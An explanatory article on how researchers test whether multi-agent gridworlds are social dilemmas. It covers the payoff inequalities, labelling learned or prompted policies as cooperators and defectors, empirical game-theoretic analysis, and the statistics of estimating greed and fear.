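# Testing whether a gridworld is a social dilemma: Schelling diagrams and empirical games built from learned policies

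## What makes a game a social dilemma, and what changes in a gridworld?

A social dilemma is a situation in which individual gain conflicts with the good of the group. In overfishing, for example, each fisher profits from a larger catch, but if they all take one, the fish run out. Game theorists have long studied social dilemmas with very small games in which two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Machine learning researchers now also study them in gridworlds, which are simulated maps of squares where software agents move around, collect things and get in each other's way. The agents learn by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error guided by a numerical reward.

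To study cooperation in a gridworld, researchers first have to know whether the gridworld poses a social dilemma. If selfish agents end up sharing the apples on a map, they may have learned to cooperate, or there may have been nothing to gain by grabbing. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) proposed a test in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They trained agents, sorted the resulting behaviour into cooperating and defecting kinds, played the kinds against each other, and checked whether the average scores met the criterion used for classic two-player dilemmas.

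### Four payoffs, four inequalities

Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns R, the reward. If both defect, each earns P, the punishment. If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator earns S, the sucker's payoff, and the defector earns T, the temptation. The names "cooperate" and "defect" follow the words human players would use for their own behaviour, as *The strategy dynamics of collective systems* points out, but the analysis uses only the payoffs.

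Leibo and colleagues call the game a social dilemma when four inequalities hold, a list they took from a 2002 paper by Michael Macy and Andreas Flache:

1. R > P. Both players prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.
2. R > S. A cooperator prefers a partner who cooperates to one who defects.
3. 2R > T + S. Steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, or P > S, or both. A player has some reason to defect.

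R > S follows from the other three conditions. If P > S, then R > P implies R > S. If T > R instead, 2R can exceed T + S only if S < R.

The two reasons to defect are called greed and fear. Greed is T − R, the gain from defecting when the other player cooperates. Fear is P − S, the loss a player avoids by defecting when the other player defects. Both words can mislead, and *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* explicitly restricts them to differences between payoffs, with no claim about what a player feels or thinks. This restriction is even more important when the players are small neural networks.

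The 2017 paper gives three standard games with these numbers:

| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Leibo and colleagues plot games on a plane, with fear on the horizontal axis and greed on the vertical axis. Chicken is at the upper left. A driver gains by holding course if the other driver swerves, but is better off swerving if the other driver holds course. Stag Hunt is at the lower right. Nobody gains by deserting a partner who is hunting the stag, but a stag hunter whose partner forages instead gets nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, at the upper right, defecting is the better choice whatever the other player does. Games at the lower left have neither greed nor fear, so nobody has a reason to defect and there is no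 dilemma.

A point's position on this plane does not settle the matter, however. Write T as R + greed and S as P − fear, and the condition 2R > T + S becomes

greed − fear < R − P.

The right-hand side, R − P, which *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* calls the value of exchange, appears on neither axis. In the Chicken game above, greed minus fear is 2 and R − P is 3, so the game meets the condition. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) fixed R at 3 and P at 1 for its experiments, so R − P was 2. With fear at −1, greed had to stay below 1 for its version of Chicken to count as a dilemma, and the paper set it at 0.5. With greed at 1, two players who took turns exploiting each other would have done as well as two who always cooperated.

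### From a matrix to an orchard

In an example gridworld, two agents share a walled orchard. An agent that steps onto an apple picks it and receives a reward of 1. A picked apple grows back only while other apples remain beside it, so if one agent picks a patch bare, no more apples grow there for either agent. Each agent sees only the squares near it, and the game lasts a thousand steps.

This is a Markov game, in which the players' joint actions over many steps change a shared state and give each player its own reward. The state here is the position of every apple and both agents. A full specification also includes each player's available actions, the probability of each next state after both act, each player's reward, and the part of the state each player observes. A policy is an agent's complete rule for choosing actions from what it observes. "Walk to the nearest apple and pick it" could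 be part of a policy, but a learned policy is usually a neural network that chooses a move from an image of the nearby squares.

An agent's return is the total reward it collects in one episode, meaning one play of the game from start to end. Since apples regrow by chance and policies may choose at random, the theory works with the expected value. Leibo and colleagues write the payoff to player i, when the two players follow a given pair of policies from a starting state, as

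V_i = E[ Σ γ^t · r_i(t) ],

where r_i(t) is the player's reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 1 this is simply the average return. In their training runs the default was 0.99, at which an apple a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of an apple in hand.

Suppose one policy picks sparingly and always leaves neighbouring apples on the ground, while another strips every patch it finds. Suppose also (the numbers are invented) that two sparing agents collect 50 apples each and two stripping agents collect 20 each. When one of each kind meet, the stripping agent collects 60 and the sparing one 10. If these two policies are the only choices, R is 50, P is 20, T is 60 and S is 10, so the orchard is a Prisoner's Dilemma with greed and fear both at 10.

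A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. Two stripping agents are in equilibrium, because one that switched alone to sparing would fall from 20 apples to 10, but two sparing agents are not, because either could go from 50 to 60 by switching to stripping. If players do not randomise, the Stag Hunt has two equilibria, one in which both hunt and one in which both forage. Chicken also has two, and in each of them one driver swerves and the other does not. Players in these games have exactly two choices, whereas the orchard allows a vast number of policies, and one that nobody has tried might earn more than stripping does against a stripping agent.

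A matrix game is a Markov game with a single state, no hidden information, and two actions called cooperate and defect. A gridworld has no such actions. In the 2017 experiments, an agent had eight actions: stepping in four directions, turning left or right, standing still, and firing a beam. An episode ran for 1,000 steps, so cooperation had to be judged from a long sequence of actions, most of which look the same whether an agent is generous or greedy. The effect of an action also depends on the situation, since taking an apple is harmless when the patch is full but ruinous when it is nearly empty.

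Cooperation also comes in degrees, since a policy may leave one apple in ten or one in two. The agents do not choose at quite the same moment. An agent that sees its neighbour start to strip a patch can join in, so the same policy may be sparing with one partner and greedy with another. Each agent must also act on a partial view, which Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) describe in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* as the predominant case in research on mixed-motive games.

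These differences can change what agents learn even on a map designed to resemble the matrix game. Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, put two agents, a stag and two plants on a five-by-five grid. Agents that reached the stag together earned 25 each, an agent that reached it alone lost 1, and a plant was worth 2. An episode ended only when both agents had received a reward, so each episode stayed close to a single choice between hunting and foraging.

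The team built eight versions with identical rewards, varying whether the agents and the stag started in fixed or random places and whether the stag walked towards the nearest agent or at random. They then trained a pair of agents five times in each version. In five versions, the pairs earned enough to show that they hunted together at least part of the time. In the other three, the combined reward rarely rose above 4, which is the total for two foragers. Two hunters earn a total of 50. The stag moved at random in all three of these versions, but also in one of the five where pairs hunted together. The payoff matrix alone would therefore not have predicted which pairs learned to hunt.

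### A game together with two sets of policies

Leibo and colleagues kept the four inequalities and changed what the letters refer to. Their sequential social dilemma combines a Markov game M with two disjoint sets of policies, Π^C for cooperating and Π^D for defecting. For a policy from each set, R is the expected payoff when both players follow the cooperating policy, and P is the expected payoff when both follow the defecting one. When one player cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator's expected payoff is S and the defector's is T. The game and policy sets form a sequential social dilemma when these four payoffs satisfy the inequalities from at least one starting state.

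The sets of cooperators and defectors need not cover every possible policy. Because cooperation is a matter of degree, researchers set thresholds on some measure of behaviour, and policies between the thresholds belong to neither set. A labelling rule is the rule researchers use to classify policies as cooperators or defectors. A cooperator here is any policy they have labelled as one, regardless of what the agent is trying to do.

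Whether a game counts as a social dilemma therefore depends on the chosen policies as well as the game. Suppose we replace the orchard's stripping policy with one that wanders aimlessly, and call the wanderer the defector. Suppose also that two wanderers collect 15 apples each, and that a wanderer paired with a sparing agent collects 15 while the sparing agent collects 55. T is then 15, below R at 50, and P is 15, below S at 55. Greed and fear are both negative, so there is no longer a dilemma, even though the orchard's squares, apples and rules haven't changed. Calling a wanderer a defector makes little sense, but the formal definition allows it, so a sensible labelling rule is needed to exclude it.

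People often describe these games without mentioning the policies. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), for example, describes a sequential social dilemma as an extension of matrix dilemmas in space and time, in which selfish actions bring immediate rewards and the harm to the group builds up later, but doesn't mention policy sets. This shorthand is fairly harmless, though it makes it easy to forget that somebody had to choose the policies before anyone could check an inequality.

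Whether a game counts as a dilemma also depends on the choice of inequalities. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, also define a dilemma as a Markov game plus two disjoint sets of policies, but they require that a player who cooperates instead of defecting raise the group's total, whatever the others do. With two players, this gives 2R > T + S, which is in the 2017 list, and T + S > 2P, which is not. All three games in the table above meet the extra condition. If the rewards in the five-by-five stag hunt of Yasir and colleagues are read directly as payoffs, that game meets the 2017 inequalities but not the extra condition, because a lone hunter and a forager together earn 1 while two foragers earn 4.

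### Filling in the table by simulation

Nobody can calculate R, S, T and P for an orchard by hand, so researchers estimate them by playing the game many times. The technique came from the study of markets. The earliest published case that Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) could identify in their survey of the field, *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, is William Walsh's 2001 doctoral dissertation. Walsh simulated an auction in which firms bid to form a supply chain, estimated what different bidding strategies earned against one another, and searched the results for approximate Nash equilibria. In 2002 he and colleagues at IBM did the same for pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three ready-made strategies, and argued for the approach as a general method. It was named empirical game-theoretic analysis soon afterwards, and Wellman's *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic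 Analysis* (2006) presented it as a way to connect game theory and simulation.

The product is an empirical game, a small game whose moves are whole policies and whose payoffs are averages over simulated episodes. Wellman and colleagues warn that it differs from the game underneath in several ways. It usually covers only some of the possible strategies, it may squeeze a long sequence of decisions into one choice, and its payoffs carry sampling error. Leibo and colleagues accepted those limits and used policies that neural networks had learned where the market studies had used ready-made bidding rules. Their procedure for two players has four steps:

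1. Train. Let agents learn in several versions of the game, for example with plentiful apples in one and scarce apples in another, so that different behaviour emerges.
2. Label. Apply a labelling rule to sort the trained policies into cooperators and defectors.
3. Play out. Draw policies from the two sets and run episodes for every pairing: two cooperators, two defectors, and one of each with either player in either role. Record what each player earns, and repeat until the averages settle.
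4. Read off. Put the averages into the matrix as R, S, T and P, check the four inequalities, and compute greed and fear to see which of the standard games, if any, the matrix resembles.

Leibo and colleagues applied these steps to two games of their own, an apple-collecting game called Gathering and a hunting game called Wolfpack. A two-by-two matrix covers only two players. For games with more, researchers plot the averages in a Schelling diagram, which shows what one player earns by cooperating and by defecting for each number of cooperators among the others.

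## How are trained policies sorted into cooperators and defectors?

Training doesn't label policies as cooperators or defectors, so researchers have to classify them before estimating payoffs, and two teams could reasonably sort the same policies differently. They may classify a policy by what it does or by how it was produced, and some teams design policies to cooperate or defect from the start.

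### A measure and two thresholds

Leibo and colleagues put their thresholds on behaviour into symbols. A measure α gives every policy a number, and two thresholds, α_c and α_d, decide the label of each policy π, with any policy in between left out:

- π is a cooperator if α(π) < α_c.
- π is a defector if α(π) > α_d.

Because α measures aggressiveness, cooperators are the policies with low scores. If α instead measured something like the amount of waste an agent cleans up, the inequalities would be reversed. The two sets must be disjoint, so α_c cannot be higher than α_d. Otherwise, a policy with a score between the two thresholds would belong to both sets.

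In the apple-collecting game Gathering, Leibo and colleagues measured how often an agent fires its beam. Two hits remove the other player from the game for a while, leaving all the apples to the shooter. The rate is the number of shots divided by the time both agents were in play. Without the division, an agent that knocked out its rival early and then had nobody to shoot at would seem less aggressive than it was.

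Suppose six policies, A to F, fire 1, 2, 5, 8, 14 and 25 times per hundred steps with both players present (the rates are invented). The two sets depend on where researchers put the thresholds:

| α_c | α_d | Cooperators | In neither set | Defectors | Defectors' average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | A, B | C, D | E, F | 19.5 |
| 6 | 10 | A, B, C | D | E, F | 19.5 |
| 3 | 20 | A, B | C, D, E | F | 25 |
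| 6 | 6 | A, B, C | none | D, E, F | 15.7 |

Each payoff in the matrix is an average over policies drawn from these sets. P, the payoff when two defectors meet, therefore reflects less aggressive play when both thresholds are 6 than when α_d is 20, even though the game and the six policies are the same. With both thresholds at 6, policies C and D also get opposite labels, although they differ by only three shots per hundred steps. A wide gap between the thresholds avoids giving opposite labels to such similar policies, but the matrix then compares two extremes and leaves out much of what the agents learned.

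A policy's measured beam rate, α(π), depends on the partner and map used in the test episodes, although the notation includes only the policy. A policy that only returns fire would score low with a partner that rarely fires and high with one that fires often, so researchers have to choose the test partners as well as the thresholds.

### Training conditions and targets

The definition allows any method of sorting policies into cooperators and defectors, as does the many-player version in *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of gridworlds for research on social dilemmas.

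Leibo and colleagues sorted the Gathering policies by the conditions they had trained in. Policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals counted as cooperators, and those trained with scarce apples and long removals counted as defectors. They used beam rates to compare environments, not to sort policies. The advantage of sorting by training conditions is that the behaviour in both sets is learned from the agents' own rewards, not scripted. The drawback is that every policy gets the label of its batch. Agents from the harsher environments fired more on average, but a peaceful policy from that batch would still count as a defector.

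People sometimes call this step "clustering" the policies, which usually means that researchers set thresholds or grouped policies by training origin. A statistical clustering algorithm instead groups policies with similar measurements, without a threshold from the researcher. Leibo and colleagues did not use such an algorithm. Researchers who use one still have to decide which groups to call cooperators.

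In some games, agents can be classified by which objects they go after. In the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent each earn 1 for any coin they pick up, but lose 2 whenever the other agent takes a coin of their colour. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, describe a cooperator as an agent that goes only for coins of its own colour, and a defector as one that tends to take them all. If both agents take everything, each coin earns one agent 1, but on average half the coins also lose the other agent 2, so the expected total is zero. Similarly, *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) treats hunting stags as cooperation and hunting hares as defection.

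Anyone can check a label of this kind by watching an episode. But a learned policy may change targets halfway through, so researchers again need a threshold for how many of the other player's coins an agent can take and still count as a cooperator.

### Building the behaviour in

Researchers can also fix an agent's label in advance by restricting its actions. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) did this for two games in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. In Harvest, an orchard game like the one described earlier, they made some agents cooperators by preventing them from picking apples in thinly stocked areas. In Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody clears waste from a water supply, they made some agents defectors by removing their ability to clean.

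In Cleanup, the defectors are agents that cannot clean. The cooperators can clean but may still leave the work to others, so Hughes and colleagues gave them a small group reward to encourage them to clean.

Controlling which agents can use an action does not always produce behaviour that is easy to label as cooperation or defection. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) ran an orchard game with twelve agents, only one of which could fire a beam that removed any agent it hit from the game for 25 steps. The armed agent learned to drive the others out of one part of the map and harvest sustainably inside it, and it collected more apples than they did. The experiment was designed to test whether agents would learn to exclude one another, not to sort policies. But this agent would count as a defector under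 a rule based on beam use and as a cooperator under a rule based on leaving enough apples to regrow.

Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents*, fixed behaviour more tightly by rewarding agents for it. Statistical discrimination means choosing partners by a visible trait, such as colour, that tends to accompany being a good partner. To study how it arises, the team needed partners that were consistently good or consistently bad.

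Their gridworld is a boat race. Six players repeatedly cross a river to reach apples, two to a boat, and each seated player can either paddle or flail. If both paddle, the boat moves one square every three steps. If either flails, the boat has only a 10 per cent chance of moving at each step, so two paddlers travel on average more than three times as fast as any other pair. A player who paddles beside a flailer loses 0.5.

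To make cooperators, the team trained agents with an extra reward of 5 for every paddling action and a penalty of 5 for every flail. To make defectors, they rewarded flailing and penalized paddling by the same amounts. All other rewards stayed in place, but the extra reward outweighed them because an apple on the far bank was worth only 1. Over 350 test episodes, the cooperators never flailed, and the defectors paddled only twice while flailing more than 200,000 times.

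The team used these fixed players to estimate what one more player would earn over eight races in groups of different make-up. Suppose the five others are three paddlers and two flailers. A sixth player earns about 800 on average by paddling and about 490 by flailing, so it has no reason to defect. A flailer's boat is slow with any partner, but a paddler's boat is fast if its partner also paddles, and with random seating the chance of that here is three in five. When paddlers are rare, flailing earns more. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the boat race is a Stag Hunt for a whole group, with fear but no greed.

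The labels fit these players almost perfectly, but ordinary learners much less well. The team also trained agents with no bonus for either stroke, using two learning algorithms, each with and without a memory, and put them among the fixed players. The paper's main text describes these learners as overwhelmingly paddling, except beside a defector, when they flailed or stopped rowing. The supplementary counts from the first race look more mixed. Paddles made up 60 to 70 per cent of rowing actions in three of the four designs and 34 per cent in the fourth, still above the 25 per cent expected from random rowing. The random figure is that low because a player can flail at every step but paddle only at every third.

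Some of that mixture could be a response to partners, who were equally likely to be paddlers or flailers, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between a learner's flailing and its partner's was 0.26 and 0.21 in the two designs without memory, and below 0.1 in the two with it. Under a labelling rule that required 90 per cent of strokes to be of one kind, the average learner in every design would belong to neither set. The figures of 800 and 490 are sound for players that always use the same stroke, but most of these learners used both.

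### Rewards and records

Researchers can change whose success an agent is rewarded for, rather than rewarding a particular action. They train one set of agents on common reward and call them cooperators, and train the other on individual reward and call them defectors. They then don't have to define in advance what cooperation looks like on a given map, which is especially useful in games where nobody knows.

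Researchers control which reward an agent is trained on, but either kind can produce the opposite of the expected behavior. An agent trained on individual reward may show restraint if restraint increases its own reward. When Perolat and colleagues left one agent alone in an orchard, it learned from its own reward to harvest efficiently and sustainably. An agent trained on common reward may do very little, because it still receives a share of what its teammates earn. Hughes and colleagues mention this "lazy agent problem" as a reason that training agents on the group's reward does not work well.

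Researchers can also label each player after the episode ends, calling it a cooperator if it cleaned and a defector if it only ate. The label then describes what the player did in the episode that produced its return, though it still depends on which actions the researchers count.

The contribution measure in *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) leaves out some of the work needed to clean the river. In the paper's version of Cleanup, played by large language models, agents turn dark waste into mid-coloured waste, then into light waste, and then clear it to water, using a different tool for each stage. In one trial with five copies of OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, agent B saw agent C lighten 4 dark cells, agent E lighten 11 mid-coloured ones, and agent D clear 12 light ones. The river needed all three agents' work, but Guo and colleagues measure an agent's contribution by the number of cells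 it cleared, so only D's work counted.

Classifying agents by their recorded behaviour has a second weakness, which more accurate counting would not fix. A payoff matrix or Schelling diagram compares what a player earns by cooperating with what it would earn by defecting alongside the same other players. An agent that did no cleaning because its neighbours had already finished might have cleaned in a group that did less. Researchers going by its record would class it as a defector, but they could not expect its policy to defect in another group.

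### Roles written into a prompt

Researchers can ask a language model in words for the behaviour they want. OpenSocialJax contains two five-player games whose rules the players must work out for themselves. In OpenCleanup, the river-cleaning game, players must discover what each pair of tools does to each kind of waste. In OpenHarvest, which is based on Harvest, they must discover how much an apple of each colour and ripeness is worth and how fast its tree recovers.

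At every step, each model receives its own notes and a text description of the squares around its agent, then replies with one action. The agents cannot talk to each other or see each other's scores. An episode has five trials of up to 400 steps each. The map and hidden rules stay the same across trials, so an agent can use what it learned in earlier trials.

To test whether the two games are social dilemmas, Guo and colleagues used a single model, GPT-6-Luna, for all five players and made each one a cooperator or a defector by adding one item to its instructions. A cooperator is told that it cares about the whole group, and that it will give up some of its own apples and spend time on work that helps everyone if this lets the others eat more. A defector is told that it cares only about its own score and wants to eat as many apples as it can. The rest of the prompt is identical, the game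 rewards every agent for its own apples, and no agent learns the others' roles.

The team ran every mixture from zero to five cooperators with three seeds each. Each seed was one full episode of five trials, for a total of 18 episodes per game. Different players held the cooperator role in different seeds, but every agent kept its role for all five trials. The team then averaged the returns over the trials.

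Write C(x) for the average return of a cooperator when x of its four co-players are cooperators, and D(x) for the average return of a defector in the same company. The diagrams came out as follows:

- In OpenHarvest, D(x) is higher than C(x) for every x from 0 to 4. A player gains by defecting whether the others cooperate or not, so the game has both greed and fear.
- In OpenCleanup, D(4) is higher than C(4), so there is greed: among four cooperators, it pays to let them do the cleaning. But C(0) is higher than D(0). A lone cooperator among four defectors earns more than it would as a fifth defector, because apples grow only if somebody cleans. There is no fear, and the incentives resemble Chicken.

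The role text is the only difference between the two prompts, so a consistent difference in returns can be attributed to it. It is harder to tell what the agents did, because the defector's instruction asks for self-interest but does not forbid cleaning. A defector may clean because it reasons that it will get no apples unless the river is clean, and it is still labelled a defector. D(0) in OpenCleanup is therefore the return of five agents told to be selfish, some of which may have cleaned, whereas Hughes and colleagues' defectors in Cleanup could not clean.

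Guo and colleagues explain the lone cooperator's advantage in a way that suggests the defectors cleaned little, but they report returns by role, not how many cells each role cleared or how many apples it left unpicked. Those counts would show whether the instruction made agents behave as their labels imply.

### The same models without a role

The main experiments in OpenSocialJax offer a partial check, because the same models played in them without a role. Guo and colleagues made teams of five copies of the same model, for eight models and three seeds per game. They told each agent that only the apples it ate counted towards its score, and said nothing about caring for the group or for itself.

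In OpenCleanup, Guo and colleagues tracked how widely the agents shared the cleaning. If s_i is agent i's share of the cells cleared, the effective number of cleaners is 1 / Σ s_i². It equals 5 when all five agents clear the same number of cells, 2 when two agents split the work evenly, and 1 when one agent does it all. This number fell over the trials for every model except the smallest, Qwen3.5-4B. A fall can mean just that agents are specialising, so the researchers also measured total cleaning. GPT-6-Luna's teams cleaned noticeably less in later trials and earned less, which the researchers interpreted as free-riding.

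Two agents in one GPT-6-Luna team ran on the same model with the same instructions, but their notes after the second trial suggest that agent A was a defector and agent C a cooperator. Agent A recorded eating 39 apples without firing at any waste or entering the river. Agent C recorded clearing 49 cells, spending 114 steps in or beside the river, and eating nothing.

Agents in OpenCleanup both cooperate and defect without being prompted to, which gives some support to the prompted roles. But unprompted agents change their behaviour. GPT-6-Luna's teams moved from cleaning towards harvesting over five trials, whereas a prompted agent has the same instruction throughout.

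The support is weaker in OpenHarvest. Without a role, GPT-6-Luna's teams stripped the orchard early in every trial and earned about as much as a simple script that eats apples as soon as it can, as one would expect of the prompted defectors. None of the reported unprompted play resembles that of the prompted cooperators, so C(x) in OpenHarvest may describe a way of playing that GPT-6-Luna adopts only when told to.

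Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 showed restraint without a role. Its OpenHarvest teams averaged 13.5 points per agent, compared with 8.9 for GPT-6-Luna's. After the first trial, one Claude agent noted that it should never take the last three apples of a patch. But from the third trial on, almost all the Claude agents concluded that holding back was not worthwhile because the others took the apples anyway.

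A model's behavior also depended on its teammates. Guo and colleagues ran mixed teams in which five different models controlled one agent each. In OpenCleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning after noting that one of the others never did. Its share of the work grew, but it earned far less than it had in a team of its own copies. In OpenHarvest, it soon stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the mixed team emptied the orchard as fast as the teams of less restrained models did. Judged by this behavior, the same model with no assigned role would count as a cooperator in OpenCleanup and a defector in OpenHarvest. Guo and colleagues assigned roles only to GPT-6-Luna, so their diagrams don't show what Claude Opus 5.5 would have earned by defecting in OpenCleanup or cooperating in OpenHarvest.

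## How are the payoffs estimated, and how certain is the resulting matrix?

Once researchers have labelled their policies, they play them against each other to estimate R, S, T and P. Leibo and colleagues drew one cooperator and one defector for each of the two player positions, which gives four match-ups, and ran an episode of each. One round in the orchard might go like this (the numbers are invented):

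| Player 1 v player 2 | Player 1's return | Player 2's return | Payoffs estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator v cooperator | 47 | 55 | R and R |
| Cooperator v defector | 14 | 52 | S and T |
| Defector v cooperator | 66 | 5 | T and S |
| Defector v defector | 12 | 30 | P and P |

The round gives two values for each payoff, which average 51 for R, 9.5 for S, 59 for T and 21 for P, so greed is 8 and fear is 11.5. Leibo and colleagues repeated such rounds with newly drawn policies until the averages converged, and estimated a separate matrix for each combination of apple regrowth time and removal time.

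An average return can barely change with each new episode while still being some distance from the true mean. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 20 apples between episodes. After 100 episodes, one more typically moves the average by only about 0.2 apples, but the average is still typically about 2 apples from the true mean.

### What the averages assume

The definitions of R, S, T and P assume that the players are symmetric, so that player 1 earns as much by defecting against a cooperator as player 2 would. This is reasonable if the map gives neither player an advantage or if starting places are assigned at random. But suppose player 1 always starts beside the best patch and gains 10 apples by defecting against a cooperator, while player 2 loses 2 by doing the same. Average greed is then 4, although player 2 has no temptation to defect. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic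 Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) handles such games by giving each player its own payoff table.

Each payoff is also an average over many policies. An average greed of 4 could mean that every defector gains 4 apples by exploiting a cooperator, or that half of them gain 20 and the other half lose 12. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they keep the returns for each policy.

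The third assumption is that plain totals can stand in for discounted returns. Leibo and colleagues define payoffs as discounted returns, but researchers often fill the matrix with plain totals, even when the agents learned from discounted rewards. This choice can change the sign of greed. Suppose a sparing agent paired with another collects 50 apples evenly over 1,000 steps, while a stripping agent in its place would collect 20 in the first 100 steps and nothing afterwards. In plain totals, greed is −30. With a discount factor of 0.99, the sparing agent's apples are worth about 5 at the start of the episode and the stripping agent's about 12.7, so greed is 7.7. The matrix of plain totals shows no temptation to strip the orchard, even though agents trained with that discount factor have a reason to learn to do it.

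### Small errors can change the game

The signs of greed and fear determine which standard game a matrix resembles, and errors of a few per cent in two payoffs can reverse the sign of their difference. Suppose researchers estimate T at 54 apples and R at 50. If T is really 5 per cent lower and R 5 per cent higher, T is 51.3, R is 52.5, and greed (T − R) is −1.2 instead of 4. If fear is positive, the game is then a Stag Hunt, in which neither of two cooperators gains by defecting, rather than the Prisoner's Dilemma that the estimates implied.

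Subtraction also increases the relative error. If T and R are estimated from separate episodes, their variances add, so when both have the same standard error, the standard error of T − R is about 1.4 times as large. Greed, which is T − R, is usually much smaller than either payoff, so an error that is small relative to T or R can be larger than greed.

### How many episodes are enough?

Suppose that estimated greed is 4 apples and that a player's return has a standard deviation of 20 apples between episodes. If researchers play n episodes in each cell and use one player's return from each, the standard error of greed is

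√(20²/n + 20²/n) = 28.3/√n.

A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. It excludes zero only if 1.96 × 28.3/√n is less than 4, which requires at least 193 episodes per cell.

That calculation assumes an estimate of exactly 4. If the true value is 4, the estimate will fall below 4 about half the time, and with 193 episodes the interval will then include zero. For an 80 per cent chance that the interval excludes zero, researchers need about 393 episodes per cell.

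### How many training runs are enough?

The 193 episodes establish the sign of greed for the particular policies that played them, but researchers usually want to know about the policies this kind of training tends to produce. Training again with a different random seed might produce a policy that steals more effectively or harvests more carefully.

Suppose average returns also have a standard deviation of 10 apples between training runs. With k independent runs per cell and m episodes for each run, the standard error of greed becomes

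√[2 × (10²/k + 20²/(k × m))].

Playing more episodes shrinks only the second term, so with five runs per cell the standard error can't fall below √(2 × 100/5), or about 6.3 apples. Five runs are also too few for the usual multiplier of 1.96. A t-distribution gives 2.3, so the 95% interval around an estimate of 4 apples extends from about −11 to 19. Because this interval includes zero, the orchard could be a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt.

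With unlimited episodes, researchers would need 49 runs per cell before the interval excluded zero. The number rises if they play fewer episodes with each run:

| Episodes per run | Runs needed per cell | Total episodes per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 241 | 241 |
| 10 | 68 | 680 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Unlimited | 49 | Unlimited |

Training a network usually takes far more computing than playing an episode with it, so it makes sense to play many episodes per training run. Beyond about a hundred, though, extra episodes save almost no computing here.

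These figures assume that the runs in each cell are independent, and that the runs behind T are independent of those behind R. Real experiments rarely meet this assumption exactly. Five cooperators and five defectors make 25 pairings from only ten policies, so one unusually skilful defector affects five of the pairings. Two agents that trained together have adapted to each other, so they don't count as two independent runs either.

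Reusing policies can also reduce the error. The same cooperators may serve as partners in the episodes for both T and R. If one of them leaves many apples for any partner, it raises both payoffs, and some of the effect cancels in T − R. The true error can therefore be larger or smaller than the formula gives, depending on the design. To tell which, researchers have to keep track of which run produced each policy.

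### Fifteen trials of the Civilization Game

*Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019), a Harvard undergraduate thesis, shows how unstable the classification can be. In its Civilization Game, players take turns on a grid and can farm their own territory or invade someone else's. A player earns 10 points for invading and loses 25 when invaded.

Long trained some agents with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and others with a version modified to reflect Thomas Hobbes's political philosophy. The modified agents also learned from each other's moves, could all be bound by a majority vote to stay on their own land, and earned a bonus for accepting this arrangement. Long counted a policy as cooperating if it made fewer than 5 invasions per hundred moves and as defecting if it made more than 15. The modified learners were cooperators under this rule, and the ordinary ones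 were defectors.

Long then played the two kinds against each other for 100,000 steps per match-up and divided the payoffs by the number of steps. One run gave R = 0.459, S = 0.426, T = 0.446 and P = 0.455. Fear was 0.029 and greed was −0.013, which makes a Stag Hunt. (The agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99, but these values are far too large to be discounted returns, so they must be plain averages per step.)

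The agents still made some random moves, so the payoffs varied between runs, and Long repeated the analysis over 15 trials. About two-thirds of the trials were Stag Hunts. Almost all had some fear, but a third also had positive greed, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma if mutual cooperation has a higher payoff (R) than mutual defection (P). Whether it does is uncertain, because in the one run with published payoffs R exceeded P by only 0.004, less than 1 per cent of either.

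Long suggests that the Civilization Game could become a Prisoner's Dilemma if the reward for invasion were larger relative to its penalty. The 15 trials show that chance alone can change the sign of greed. If ten of them were Stag Hunts, a 95 per cent interval for the long-run share of Stag Hunts is roughly 42 to 85 per cent, so they may make up less than half of all runs.

A match-up of 100,000 steps also contains much less information than 100,000 independent observations, because what happens at one step affects the next. Long does not say whether the agents were trained from scratch for each trial. If the same policies played in all 15 trials, the results do not reflect differences between training runs.

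### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data researchers already have. Suppose they have recorded 200 episodes for each match-up in the orchard. For each match-up, they draw 200 episodes at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They then recalculate greed and fear, and repeat the whole process a few thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the greed values forms an interval for greed. The share of resampled matrices that are Prisoner's Dilemmas, Stag Hunts and so on shows how firmly the data support the classification.

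Drawing whole episodes is better than drawing each player's return separately. When a defector meets a cooperator, an episode that is good for one may be bad for the other, so T and S are linked. Whole episodes preserve this link, which matters for checking that 2R exceeds T + S.

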